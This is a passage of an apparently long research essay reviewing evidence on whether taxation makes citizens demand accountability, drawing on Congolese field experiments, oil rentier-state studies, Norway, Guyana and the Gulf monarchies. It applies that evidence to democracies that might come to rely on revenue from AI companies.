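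The share of owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. To test whether people also wanted more of a say, Weigel used two real channels to the provincial government. Officials held town hall meetings about taxes and spending, and people could leave anonymous evaluations of the government in a locked box downtown for the governor and other top officials to read.

| | Untaxed neighborhoods | Increase in taxed neighborhoods |
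|---|---|---|
| Attended a town hall meeting | 17% | 4.5 points |
| Submitted an evaluation | 9.9% | 2.4 points |
| Did at least one | 16% | 5.0 points |
| Did both | 3.5% | 2.7 points |

(The first row covers fewer people because the government canceled later meetings when violence increased, which is why its base is higher than the one for doing at least one.)

The third row shows the main result, a 31 percent increase in participation. Travel and lost time cost the average participant about a day's household income. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

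Within the taxed neighborhoods, owners whom collectors had registered were about 4 percentage points more likely to participate than owners they had missed, but registered owners who paid participated no more than those who didn't. This counts against the idea that paying makes people feel entitled to a say. It fits better with the idea that people participate to bargain, since those who haven't paid yet can still offer to. Most comments at the meetings were demands for public services or a more inclusive government in exchange for future payment. One person complained about the erosion threatening local neighborhoods and asked, "so why should we pay?"

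Weigel considers the evidence on mechanisms suggestive. When he used the random assignment of collectors to check the result for registration, the estimate was still positive but too imprecise to be statistically significant. Some people who had paid also took part, although they had nothing left to withhold that year. Alternatively, the campaign may have convinced people that the government was now worth lobbying. Residents of taxed neighborhoods came to think that the government knew more about taxpayers and wasted less of their money. But households that collectors visited several times were no more active than those they visited once.

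The treatment also combined registration with a request for money, so the experiment can't show whether a census taker who wrote a number on the wall and asked for nothing would have had the same effect. A state funded by AI revenue would still have to register people to pay them. If registration is enough to prompt demands, its citizens might make them about as often as citizens who are taxed.

In a later experiment in the same city, either state agents or local chiefs collected the tax. *Delegating Tax Collection Does Not Adversely Affect Demand for Accountability* (Ahrenshop, Bergeron and colleagues, 2023) studied 101 of the neighborhoods. About a year after collection, 2,631 households could request a public audit of an antipoverty program, and about 17 percent requested an audit of the state. It made no difference who had collected the tax, even though chiefs had persuaded more people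 to pay. Addressing people as "taxpayers" on the request form had no effect either. If people in Kananga made demands of the government because they felt they had paid for it, one would expect that reminder to have affected their requests.

### Losing money that was yours

Games allow a closer look at how people react to a tax, but they are less realistic. Lucy Martin ran a set of them in Uganda for *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (2014). One player, the leader, decided how much of a common fund to share with another, the citizen. In some games the fund came from a tax on money the citizen already had, and in others it came from outside. The citizen could then give up some of her own money to punish the leader. Citizens were more willing to do so when the fund came from their taxes.

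Martin explains this by loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Suppose one citizen starts with 10, pays 4 in tax and gets 2 back, while another starts with 6, pays no tax and gets 2 from a foreign grant. Both end up with 8, but the first has lost 2 and the second has gained 2. If a loss feels twice as large as an equal gain, the taxed citizen feels as if she had lost 4, while the other feels she has gained 2. Only the taxed citizen has a loss to be angry about, even though the leader gave both the same amount.

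The difference may depend on where the money came from. Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, separated two features that distinguish taxes from windfalls: people earn the money they pay in tax, and they hold it before the government takes it. In her experiment, taxation increased the demand for accountability when both features were present. The table below applies this to real sources of revenue.

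| Source of revenue | Did citizens earn the money? | Did they hold it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax that self-employed people pay | Yes | Yes |
| Income tax that employers withhold | Yes | No |
| Consumption tax on spending out of wages | Yes | Yes, though few people notice the tax |
| Consumption tax on spending out of state payments | No | Yes |
| Oil revenue or taxes on AI companies | No | No |

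Only the first row clearly has both features, and it accounts for a small part of revenue in most rich countries. Payslips that show the tax may make employees feel that they once held the money. If payslips don't have this effect, withholding may have weakened this source of pressure decades ago, and automation would have less of it to remove. Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax would increasingly fall on money that people held but had not earned.

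Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) tested the question with a field experiment in an Indonesian district. She led some people to think of the district's budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more likely to monitor the budget and to take action against the incumbent, for instance by sending in a postcard. Nobody's taxes changed, so how people thought about public money was enough to affect what they did.

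### Equal demands over oil, aid and taxes

The largest direct test of whether being taxed makes people hold governments to account found no effect. De la Cuesta and colleagues (2019), in *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, ran identical experiments on representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans. They told people about government money from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and gave them ways to act on it. Roughly half took some action to monitor the money, whichever source they had heard about. In similar experiments, members of parliament didn't expect more pressure over taxes than over the other sources.

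Participants seem to have been paying attention, because they responded to another part of the experiment, demanding more accountability for aid that went to non-governmental organizations than for revenue that went to the government. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest two reasons why the source of the money made no difference. Much of the tax is value-added tax, which people pay without noticing, and many people feel that oil and aid money belongs to them anyway. The second reason is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with rentier states, which assumes that people don't much mind how a government spends money they never paid.

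A review by Tsai and colleagues for the Transparency and Accountability Initiative found only six studies from 2010 to 2016 with data on what individual citizens expect or do. Four compared survey results across countries, and three of those found no relationship between taxation and citizens' demands. The other two, by Paler and by Martin, each found a clear effect within a single country. One of the three null results also came from de la Cuesta's team, so it may not be fully independent of the 2019 study.

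Martin and de la Cuesta's team reached different results in Uganda. The most likely explanation is that Martin's treatment was stronger. Martin took money away from players who had it in front of them, while de la Cuesta's team told people where public money came from. The treatment in Kananga was also strong, because a collector stood at the door. A later game in Uganda supports this explanation. According to Dom and colleagues, de la Cuesta's team found in 2023 that a visible direct tax made citizens much more willing to pay to punish leaders than a less visible indirect tax did. The team also found that many Ugandans who pay indirect taxes don't report paying them.

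A tax seems to prompt demands when people notice that the state is taking their money, so the mix of taxes matters. A government that replaced income tax with value-added tax could take the same amount from the same people and face less pressure over how it spent it. But people can notice a tax without knowing how much they pay. A 1995 British survey, which Dom and colleagues cite, found that people overestimated what they paid in both income tax and value-added tax.

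### What governments do with the money

Citizens' demands matter only if governments respond to them. Weigel measured what people asked for and what they thought of the government, but his experiment doesn't show that the province changed its policies in response. Better evidence on whether governments respond comes from Latin American local governments, where researchers can compare how the same kind of official uses tax money and money from other sources.

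In *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017), Lucie Gadenne studied a Brazilian program that helped municipalities modernize their tax administration. Municipalities that joined collected more tax and used it to improve local school infrastructure. She compared this with federal grants, which jump when a municipality's population passes certain thresholds. Extra grants of a similar size had no detectable effect on infrastructure.

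Luis Martínez's *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2019) found a similar contrast in Colombia. It compared increases in property tax revenue that followed updates to official land values with increases in oil royalties that followed rises in the world oil price. The extra tax revenue improved education, health care and water supply more than the extra royalties did. Higher royalties also made the authorities more likely to discipline local officials for misconduct.

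These are some of the strongest results for the hypothesis, because they concern what governments did and hold the form of government fixed. Both also compare tax with other revenue, so they don't merely show that richer governments provide more. But they don't show that taxpayers' demands made the difference. A mayor with a property tax collects more when good schools raise house prices, so he has a reason to build them even if nobody complains. Brazilian municipalities also chose to join the tax program, and those with ambitious mayors may have joined sooner. Better tax offices might also improve administration in general.

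A government that profits from its people's prosperity has some reason to look after them even if they demand nothing, so it matters less at first whether officials are responding to revenue or to citizens' demands. That reason would weaken if the revenue came from data centers, which need electricity and cooling water but few educated workers. The motive matters more when people want something that doesn't raise revenue, such as a nursing home or a limit on police surveillance, because they can then rely only on what they can demand.

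### From Kananga to rich countries

A new, visible tax can lead people to make demands of their government, at least where the state had mostly ignored them before. The evidence is weaker that a government's reliance on taxes is enough to have this effect, since people in Ghana and Uganda cared as much about oil money as about tax money. There is good evidence that local governments spend tax revenue better than windfalls, though the reason is uncertain. The evidence that taxes produce lasting institutions comes from contested medieval history and from comparisons between countries, where cause and effect are hard to separate.

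Kananga differs from a rich democracy in several ways. Most of its residents had never dealt with the tax authorities, whereas a Danish employee has been in the tax register since her first job. The effect was larger in neighborhoods that had had less contact with the state. The Congolese government also canceled elections in 2016 and 2017, so town halls and complaint forms were among the few ways to reach it. In a country with competitive elections, people who pay no tax can still vote, so taxes may add little to the pressure on politicians. Taxes could also matter more there, because angry taxpayers can vote a government out as well as complain to it.

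The experiments also test the opposite of the change automation would bring. They impose a tax, or remind people of one, and test whether people make new demands. Automation would remove taxes from people who have paid them for generations and whose parties, newspapers and habits grew up around arguments about public money. The experiments don't show whether those institutions and habits would decay, or how quickly.

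Alaska offers a small hint that people will defend public money they neither earned nor paid in. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980, when oil revenue was surging, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 1999 it asked voters whether it could spend part of the fund's earnings on public services, and more than 80 percent said no. But they were defending their own checks, and the vote doesn't show whether Alaskans watch the rest of the budget as closely as people who pay for it.

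## The dispute over whether oil revenue weakens democracy

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether oil causes autocracy. Most countries that depend on oil have had autocratic governments for nearly all of their independent history, and Kulveit and colleagues see them as a warning about governments that stop needing their people's taxes. Alaska, however, was already part of a democracy when it began to depend on oil.

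The economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the modern idea of the rentier state in a 1970 essay on Iran. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the essay was mostly about industrial development. It ended with the observation that a government that can grow without taxing its citizens becomes independent of them, and can afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that only a few people in a rentier state produce the rent, while most distribute or use it. Giacomo Luciani, who set the 40 percent threshold for oil revenue, argued that people who pay little or no tax have less reason to demand a say in government.

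These scholars mostly studied Middle Eastern countries that had always been autocracies, so they could say that oil kept regimes stable but not that it had made them autocratic. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, and described three ways in which oil might hold democracy back:

- **The rentier effect.** The government keeps taxes low and spends heavily on patronage. It may also use the money to stop independent groups, such as business associations, from forming.
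- **The repression effect.** The government can afford larger security forces.
- **The modernization effect.** Economic growth usually brings more education and more specialized jobs, which make people better at organizing and harder to replace. Oil can make a country rich without either.

Ross estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 democracy scale. He found some support for each mechanism, but his measures explained only a small part of the effect. When he added the share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes to his equation, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Adding military spending shrank it by 6 percent.

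### Comparing a country with itself

Oil producers differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, such as their colonial history. Ross controlled for several differences, including income and religion, but nobody can measure them all. Country fixed effects account for the differences that don't change over time by giving each country its own baseline, so the estimate depends only on how far each country moves from that baseline.

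Suppose a kingdom called Sandland scores 15 out of 100 for democracy before it finds oil and 20 afterward. Cornland, which has no oil, goes from 60 to 80 over the same years. If we compare only the final scores, we attribute a gap of 60 points to oil, although 45 of them existed before the discovery. With fixed effects for countries and years, the estimate is 15 points, the amount by which Sandland's gain fell short of Cornland's. If we look at Sandland alone, oil seems to have done no harm, because the country's score rose by 5 points.

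Ross mentioned in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this their main objection to the literature. They collected data covering a much longer period to follow each country before and after it came to rely on resources. In the version published in 2011, with data going back to 1800, they found no resource curse. They also looked at 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. Democracy tended to fall as resource wealth rose in only eight of them, while the two rose together in 19.

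Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that the country-by-country analysis had no comparison group, which is the mistake of looking at Sandland alone. They also objected to the assumption that oil had the same effect throughout two centuries. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts. Andersen and Ross cite one estimate that expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

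The table shows how often autocracies became democracies in an average year. Oil producers are countries with more than $100 of oil income per person, and major producers have more than $500.

| Period | Countries below $100 | Oil producers | Major producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate in both periods, while the rate for other autocracies more than doubled. This suggests that oil helped rulers survive a wave of democratization that brought down many other autocrats.

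The size of the estimated effect depends heavily on the year in which the change is assumed to have happened. In one of Andersen and Ross's models with fixed effects, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change, because the data on nationalization are too poor. But the timing fits rentier theory, which is about money that reaches the government. When oil profits went to foreign shareholders, rulers had much less to spend on patronage or police.

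### When the oil runs down

If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should expose them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then declined for at least ten years. They estimated

$$Y_{c,t} = \alpha_c + \gamma_t + \sum_{\substack{R=-10 \\ R \neq -1}}^{20} \beta_R\,\mathbf{1}\{R_{c,t}=R\} + \epsilon_{c,t}$$

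Here $Y_{c,t}$ is country $c$'s score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index in year $t$. The fixed effect $\alpha_c$ is the country's baseline, and $\gamma_t$ is the effect common to all 36 countries that year. $R$ counts the years since the peak, and the term in braces equals 1 when the country is at that point and 0 otherwise. Each $\beta_R$ shows how far democracy had moved, relative to the trend, since the year before the peak. The last term, $\epsilon_{c,t}$, is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

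In the ten years before the peak, the estimates stayed within half a point of zero on a 100-point scale. They then rose to 5 points after five years, 7 after ten and 9 after fifteen. The increase after fifteen years was about 13 points for the 22 countries that peaked after 1980. It was about 8 points for the 14 that peaked earlier, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and had fallen by about 10 percent of GDP after a decade. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while repression did not increase.

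The estimates are imprecise because they cover only 36 countries. The standard error on the 9-point rise implies a range of roughly 3 to 15 points. Some of the production peaks also coincided with other events. Iraq's production peaked in 1979, just before its war with Iran, and Egypt's in 2009, just before the Arab Spring. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries with such overlaps and got similar results after excluding them.

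The 13 points measure progress relative to other oil producers. Compared with countries that had no oil, the producers that peaked after 1980 were losing ground until the peak and mostly stopped losing it afterward. That change is still in the direction rentier theory predicts, but it is less dramatic than a 13-point rise sounds.

The study also can't separate the effect of a government's need for taxes from the effect of its need for money in general. A ruler whose revenue falls by a tenth of GDP has less to spend on soldiers and subsidies, and may lose power for that reason even if he never tries to tax anyone. The finding would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument that governments listen to the people who fund them only if the need for taxes explains it.

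### Does the kind of oil matter, or the kind of country?

Victor Menaldo later argued in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that poor institutions lead to dependence on oil, rather than the reverse, because governments too weak to tax their people turn to oil as the easiest money available. This could explain part of the difference between countries, especially when researchers measure oil as a share of the economy, since a country with little other industry will look dependent on even a small oil field. But it doesn't easily explain why a gap opened around 1980. Reverse causation can also make a curse harder to detect. Rich democracies invest more in extraction, as Andersen and Ross note, and that makes oil look better for democracy than it is.

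Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) argues that oil has two opposite effects. It makes power more valuable, which gives autocrats more reason to hold on to it. But it also lets a government pay for services for the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear democracy. He expects the second effect to be stronger in unequal countries with substantial wealth outside the oil industry, as in much of Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites his finding that oil-rich countries there were more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize. In Venezuela, long the leading example, parties used oil money to sustain a democracy for four decades after 1958. Hugo Chávez then dismantled much of that democracy, helped by another oil boom.

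Oil fields also differ in how much profit they yield. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, point out that most studies measure the value of oil sold or exported, although the theory is about rents, the revenue left after costs. They used data on more than 3,800 major fields from 1980 to 2012 to estimate how difficult the oil was to extract. Highly profitable oil that was cheap to extract was associated with less democracy, as rentier theory predicts. Oil that was hard to extract was not, and the hardest to extract may have been associated with slightly more democracy.

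Smith and Waldner doubt that there is a general curse. They argue that the evidence for one comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, including several tiny states that might not have survived as separate countries in other circumstances. When they correct for this survivorship bias, they find no curse, and they think oil may have helped some new democracies last. When Ross allowed for the Arabian Peninsula being different in his original analysis, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent but remained statistically significant.

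How Gulf rulers deal with their citizens is therefore a separate question. For other countries, the most defensible conclusion is that highly profitable oil helped some autocracies survive once governments controlled it. The evidence that oil has this effect everywhere is much weaker.

### Oil money in a democracy

A country that is already a democracy when it discovers oil more closely resembles a rich democracy with AI revenue. Some political scientists, including Kevin Morrison, argue that oil stabilizes whatever regime is in place, so it should help democracies survive too. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) tested this in *The Political Resource Curse*, using data on 166 countries, in some cases going back to 1816. (Clark also co-developed the model of exit and voice.) They estimated separately how resource income affects an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy and a democracy's chance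 of remaining one.

They did not use country fixed effects, because in their kind of model these drop every country that never changes regime. That would have removed 83 of the 166 countries, including 58 permanent autocracies. If oil kept some of those 58 autocratic, dropping them would remove evidence for the resource curse. But leaving out fixed effects makes their results more vulnerable to unmeasured differences between countries.

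Wiens and colleagues found that for an autocracy as dependent on resources as Saudi Arabia, a 10 percent increase in dependence lowered the chance of being a democracy the following year by about 12 percent, for example from 5 to 4.4 percent. They found an effect close to zero for democracies, and concluded that oil helps autocracies persist but neither destroys nor protects established democracies.

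This is reassuring, but the data contain almost no democracies that depended mainly on resource income. Every country in which resource income averaged at least a quarter of GDP was an autocracy. Norway, the standard example of a democracy that handled oil well, is in Wiens and colleagues' low-dependence group, where resource income averaged between 3 and 8 percent of GDP.

Norway had held elections with universal suffrage for over half a century when it found large oil reserves in 1969. It also had a capable tax administration, and Norwegians still pay substantial income taxes and a standard value-added tax of 25 percent. Because most of the oil revenue goes into a sovereign wealth fund, withdrawals from it cover only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of oil money and stay democratic while it still needs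 its workers, but not what would happen if that need disappeared.

Guyana is a harder test because its democracy was fragile when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. Oil already provides over 37 percent of government revenue, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. The country's democracy score fell after 2018. The government lost a vote of no confidence that year, delayed the election for over a year and then refused for five months to accept defeat.

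*Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) argues that oil was not the main cause. The party with the most votes wins the presidency outright, voting follows ethnic lines, and the party that refused to leave office had rigged elections long before anybody found oil. Swenson and Schmoll also looked for Ross's mechanisms and found little sign of them. Public employment rose only from 22 to 23 percent of the workforce between 2017 and 2021, and police spending grew more slowly than the total budget.

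The crisis began before the first oil flowed in December 2019, so oil revenue can't have caused it, though the prospect of that revenue may have made office more attractive. It is also too early to judge the revenue's own effect. In the 2025 election, a new party came second after promising people more of the oil money and campaigning against the contract with ExxonMobil's consortium. This fits the finding from Ghana and Uganda that people can care as much about oil money as about their taxes.

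### Comparing oil rents with AI revenue

AI revenue would resemble oil revenue most closely in how few people produce it. A government could draw a large income from a handful of companies and data centers, much as Beblawi described, while most people lived on what it distributed. Oil states became rich without needing many skilled workers, but AI could reverse the social changes in Ross's third mechanism by making an economy's existing skilled workers unnecessary.

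Both kinds of income also vary in profitability. Brooks and Kurtz's result suggests that the parallel is strongest if AI companies can charge monopoly prices instead of having to sell close to cost.

A major difference between AI revenue and oil revenue is that AI companies can move more easily. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, draw on a distinction between captive assets, which a state can easily seize, and fugitive assets, which can escape it. Oil is captive, and data centers are fairly captive once built, but software, patents and taxable profits are not. A government that relied on AI taxes would therefore be less independent than the Saudi government, though not necessarily more responsive to its citizens.

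Many countries may receive little AI revenue. If the profits go to companies abroad, these countries would resemble oil producers before the 1970s, a period for which Andersen and Ross find no clear resource curse. But the governments of those oil producers could still tax other work. A government that lost its wage taxes and couldn't tax AI profits would be short of money and might need its remaining taxpayers more than before.

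Ownership matters for Dunning's argument too. Oil under the ground usually belongs to the state, so a government can spend the proceeds without taking anything from the rich. But AI companies belong to their shareholders, so taxing them to pay everyone an income would be the kind of redistribution that, in his account, makes the rich fear democracy. Income from a public fund that already owned a large part of the industry would be more like oil revenue.

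Norway chose to keep taxing wages, but automation may remove that option too. Masi and colleagues found in 62 developing countries that income from concentrated resources such as oil was associated with weaker tax systems, except where institutions such as parliaments and courts constrained the government. Such institutions can stop a government from neglecting taxes that people are able to pay, but they can't preserve a tax on wages if nobody earns any. In this respect, AI could weaken the link between governments and taxpayers more than oil did.

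The best-supported version of the oil finding is enough to raise concern about countries that are already autocracies. A ruler who controlled large AI revenues could spend them on patronage and police, as rulers of oil states have done with oil revenues. The warning to democracies depends on a different claim, that an elected government becomes less responsive when it is funded by rents, even if elections continue. Most of the research on oil doesn't test this claim, because it measures whether a country is a democracy or how democratic its institutions are.

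The most relevant evidence comes from inside democracies. Smith and Waldner describe a study of American states by Ellis Goldberg and colleagues (2008) that used data going back to the late 1920s. States with larger oil and coal rents had lower taxes, and their governors won by wider margins. A governor who faces less competition has less reason to worry about voters, although wide margins could also mean that voters liked low taxes and got them. The Colombian towns that spent property taxes better than oil royalties offer similar evidence. Neither study compared what governments did with what their citizens wanted, and the warning about AI depends on that comparison.

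## Gulf monarchies that need little from their citizens

The six Arab Gulf monarchies are the closest existing examples of governments that can do without their citizens' taxes. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can nearly do without their citizens' work as well, because foreigners fill almost all private-sector jobs, as AI systems might elsewhere. The table shows the situation in the mid-2020s, before war disrupted the region's oil exports.

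| | Oil and gas share of revenue | Citizens' share of population | Citizens' share of private-sector workers | Employed citizens on the public payroll | Main taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 88% | about 30% | about 5% | about 80% | 15% on profits of foreign companies and large multinationals |
| Qatar | about 80% | 10–15% | about 1% | over 80% | 10% on foreign owners' profits, 15% for large multinationals |
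| UAE | roughly half | about 10% | 2–3% | most | 5% value-added tax, 9% on profits |
| Saudi Arabia | about 60% | about 55% | about 20% | about half | 15% value-added tax, 20% on foreign owners' profits |
| Bahrain | about 60% | just under half | 15–20% | about a third | 10% value-added tax |
| Oman | about 70% | just over half | about 20% | about half | 5% value-added tax, 15% on profits |

Kuwait's revenue and payroll figures come from the IMF's *Kuwait* (2026). The other figures are approximate, and the payroll column is the least certain because some of these countries leave soldiers out of their employment statistics.

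In the year to March 2025, oil brought in 19.4 billion of the 22.1 billion dinars of revenue in Kuwait's budget, while taxes and fees brought in 0.6 billion. The government spent about sixteen times as much on its employees as it collected in taxes and fees. The budget leaves out the income from Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund. If we add the IMF's estimate of that income and of some profits from state companies, oil's share of revenue falls from 88 to 53 percent, but the share from taxes and fees also falls, to less than 2 percent. A lower resource share doesn't mean a government needs its taxpayers more. A government that lived on income from shares in AI companies would also have a lower resource share without needing its taxpayers more.

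The war with Iran that began in February 2026 cut off much of the region's oil income. According to the World Bank's *Kuwait*, published that April, disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had stopped all of Kuwait's oil exports. Saudi Arabia could send oil to the Red Sea by pipeline, and Oman's main ports lie outside the strait, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hormuz Shock Hits Gulf Economies, Saudi Arabia Takes Center Stage in 2026* notes. Even without exports, Kuwait's government didn't have to turn to its citizens for money. Its fund held about 640 percent of GDP at the end of 2025, enough to cover roughly twelve years of government spending.

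### What citizens receive and who goes without

A Kuwaiti who works for the state earns 40 to 60 percent more than in a comparable private job, with shorter hours and more security. Kuwait's energy subsidies cost 7 percent of GDP in 2024. The state also gives families land or a house and interest-free loans, though more than 105,000 families are on the waiting list. Elsewhere in the Gulf, the government pays part of the salary of many citizens who work for private employers, according to the political scientist Michael Herb, interviewed in Arab Times' *The Gulf's shift away from oil is slow* (2026). In household accounts like those Britain and France publish, almost all Gulf citizens would count as large net recipients.

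Citizens of the Gulf monarchies can't vote their rulers out and can be imprisoned for publicly criticizing them. Their benefits also depend on citizenship, which the government can take away, so even a benefit that the law grants to every citizen is insecure. Kuwait stripped several opposition figures of their nationality in the 2010s, and a much larger campaign since 2024 has affected thousands of people, according to Euronews' *الكويت تشدد قانون الجنسية* (2026).

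Most of the harm from having no leverage falls on migrant workers. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer, and a worker who organizes a strike risks deportation. The Gulf economies could not function without migrants, but employers can easily replace any one of them, so a threat to go home gives a migrant little leverage unless many make it together. Gulf governments still tax migrants. A Bangladeshi cleaner in Riyadh pays the same value-added tax as a Saudi, but can't claim the cash payments that compensate poorer Saudis for it.

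Migrants have gained most when outsiders took up their cause. After years of foreign scrutiny over its World Cup preparations, Qatar let most workers change jobs without their employer's permission in 2020 and introduced a minimum wage of about $275 a month in 2021.

### Similar wealth, different parliaments

*The Wages of Oil* (Herb, 2015) compares Kuwait and the UAE because Kuwaitis had more say in government than Emiratis, even though both countries are small, very rich and ruled by families that live on oil. For decades Kuwait had the most influential parliament in the Gulf monarchies, while the UAE's rulers chose who could vote for a body that only gave advice.

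The most important difference was a rule in Kuwait's 1962 constitution that let a majority of the National Assembly's elected members withdraw confidence from a minister (Herb 2016, *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly*). The members never won such a vote, but several ministers resigned because they expected to lose one. Bahrain's lower house needed a two-thirds majority to withdraw confidence, and the other four monarchies had no such procedure.

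Herb's comparison of Gulf ports casts doubt on the common explanation that Kuwait developed a powerful parliament because it had strong merchants before it had oil. In the early twentieth century, steamers made 34 visits to Kuwait, 50 to Dubai and 65 to Manama in Bahrain, so all three had sizable merchant classes, but only Kuwait ended up with a powerful parliament. Kuwait's merchants also lost influence after a ruler imposed taxes on them and no longer had to rely on their voluntary contributions. As the theories of Levi and of Clark and colleagues would suggest, the merchants had more leverage when they could withhold their money.

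Herb gives more weight to Iraq, which threatened newly independent Kuwait in 1961. The ruling family wanted its citizens' support, and the constitution followed a year later. The family shut the parliament in 1976 and again in 1986, and in 1990 replaced it with a much weaker council. Iraq invaded that summer. After Kuwait's liberation, its foreign allies and citizens pressed the family to restore the constitution, and it did. Citizens elsewhere in the Gulf also demanded a say, but without a comparable foreign threat they gained little.

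Kuwait's rulers therefore shared power when they needed loyalty, even though they didn't need taxes. The table has no column for this need, and a measure of dependence based only on revenue and work would also leave it out.

Kuwaiti voters used the parliament largely to protect what the state gave them. Herb's earlier article *A Nation of Bureaucrats* (2009) argues that the parliament represented citizens on the state payroll, who had little to gain from private businesses because these paid hardly any tax and employed few citizens. Kuwait now spends more on public wages and energy subsidies, relative to GDP, than any other Gulf monarchy, and has the weakest infrastructure of the group. This looks like a response to voters, although Kuwait would probably have a larger wage bill than Qatar or the UAE anyway, because citizens make up more of its population.

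The UAE built an economy around foreigners, which has reduced its dependence on oil without making it more dependent on its citizens. In a column for the Economic Research Forum, Herb argues that Gulf economies can diversify with or without citizens' labor, and that employers prefer foreign workers.

### How Kuwait lost its parliament

In 2016 Herb thought that half a century of elections had entrenched Kuwait's parliament, making it harder for the ruling family to close. In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved it five weeks after an election and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He and his cabinet have made laws by decree ever since. In August 2026, for example, the cabinet approved new rules on courts and nationality at one meeting (Arab Times, *Kuwait Cabinet Approves Major Judicial, Economic Court and Nationality Law Reforms*, 2026).

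The nationality decree took away naturalized Kuwaitis' right to vote or run for office, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). No Kuwaiti can currently use that right in a parliamentary election.

In September 2026 Kuwait's highest ordinary court sentenced several former members of parliament to prison for offenses that included spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, *Kuwait*, 2026). Musallam al-Barrak, who used to win more votes than any other Kuwaiti politician, was sentenced to three years but had already left the country. That November, the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Anba still described the constitution, on its 64th anniversary, as the social contract between ruler and people (*الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية*, 2026).

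Closing the parliament also made fiscal changes easier. Members had refused for years to renew the government's authority to borrow, which lapsed in 2017. The government restored it by decree in March 2025. That January, it had extended its 15 percent profits tax to all large multinationals, according to the IMF (2025), and it is working on plans for a value-added tax. Under tax bargaining, we would expect a government that wants new taxes to give people more of a say. Kuwait's government instead took away citizens' say first, though it has not yet introduced a tax that falls mainly on them.

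Kuwait lived on oil for the whole time it had a parliament, so the state's low dependence on its citizens can't explain why the emir closed it in 2024. The threat from Iraq had faded after 2003, which removed one reason to keep citizens' support. Many Kuwaitis were also tired of the deadlock between elected members and a cabinet that voters hadn't chosen. Few people openly resisted the closure, but this is poor evidence of consent when people can go to prison for a post on social media.

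### Taxes without a new say

Gulf governments have started to tax their people more, which offers a rough test of whether new taxes lead to new demands. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018, followed by Bahrain in 2019 and Oman in 2021. Saudi Arabia tripled its rate in 2020, and Bahrain doubled its rate in 2022. Several governments also raised fuel and electricity prices. Kuwait and Qatar, which have more oil and gas income per citizen than Saudi Arabia, Bahrain or Oman, still have no value-added tax.

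Oman will go further in 2028, when it becomes the first Gulf country to tax personal income. *The Personal Income Tax Law* (Al-Farsi, 2026) describes a 5 percent tax on income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) a year, for Omanis and foreigners alike. Someone who earned 50,000 rials would owe at most 400, or 0.8 percent of their income. Officials expect about 99 percent of people to pay nothing, so the tax will show more about how wealthy residents react to being taxed than about how most Omanis would.

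People have complained about the new costs, and rulers have sometimes given them money to calm them. Within a week of the Saudi tax and fuel price increases of January 2018, the king granted state employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month. The government withdrew the allowance in 2020, just before it tripled the tax. In Oman, unemployed people protested in several towns a few weeks after the 2021 tax began, and the sultan ordered the creation of 32,000 jobs. The protesters mostly wanted work, so we can't attribute their demands to the tax.

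None of the countries that introduced a value-added tax gave its citizens substantially more control over the government afterward. Qatar, which didn't introduce one, held its first national legislative election in 2021 and abolished such elections by referendum three years later. These cases are only weak evidence against the idea that taxes reliably produce representation, because the taxes are low, shoppers may barely notice them, and demanding a parliament in return would be seriously risky.

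### Why rulers still court their citizens

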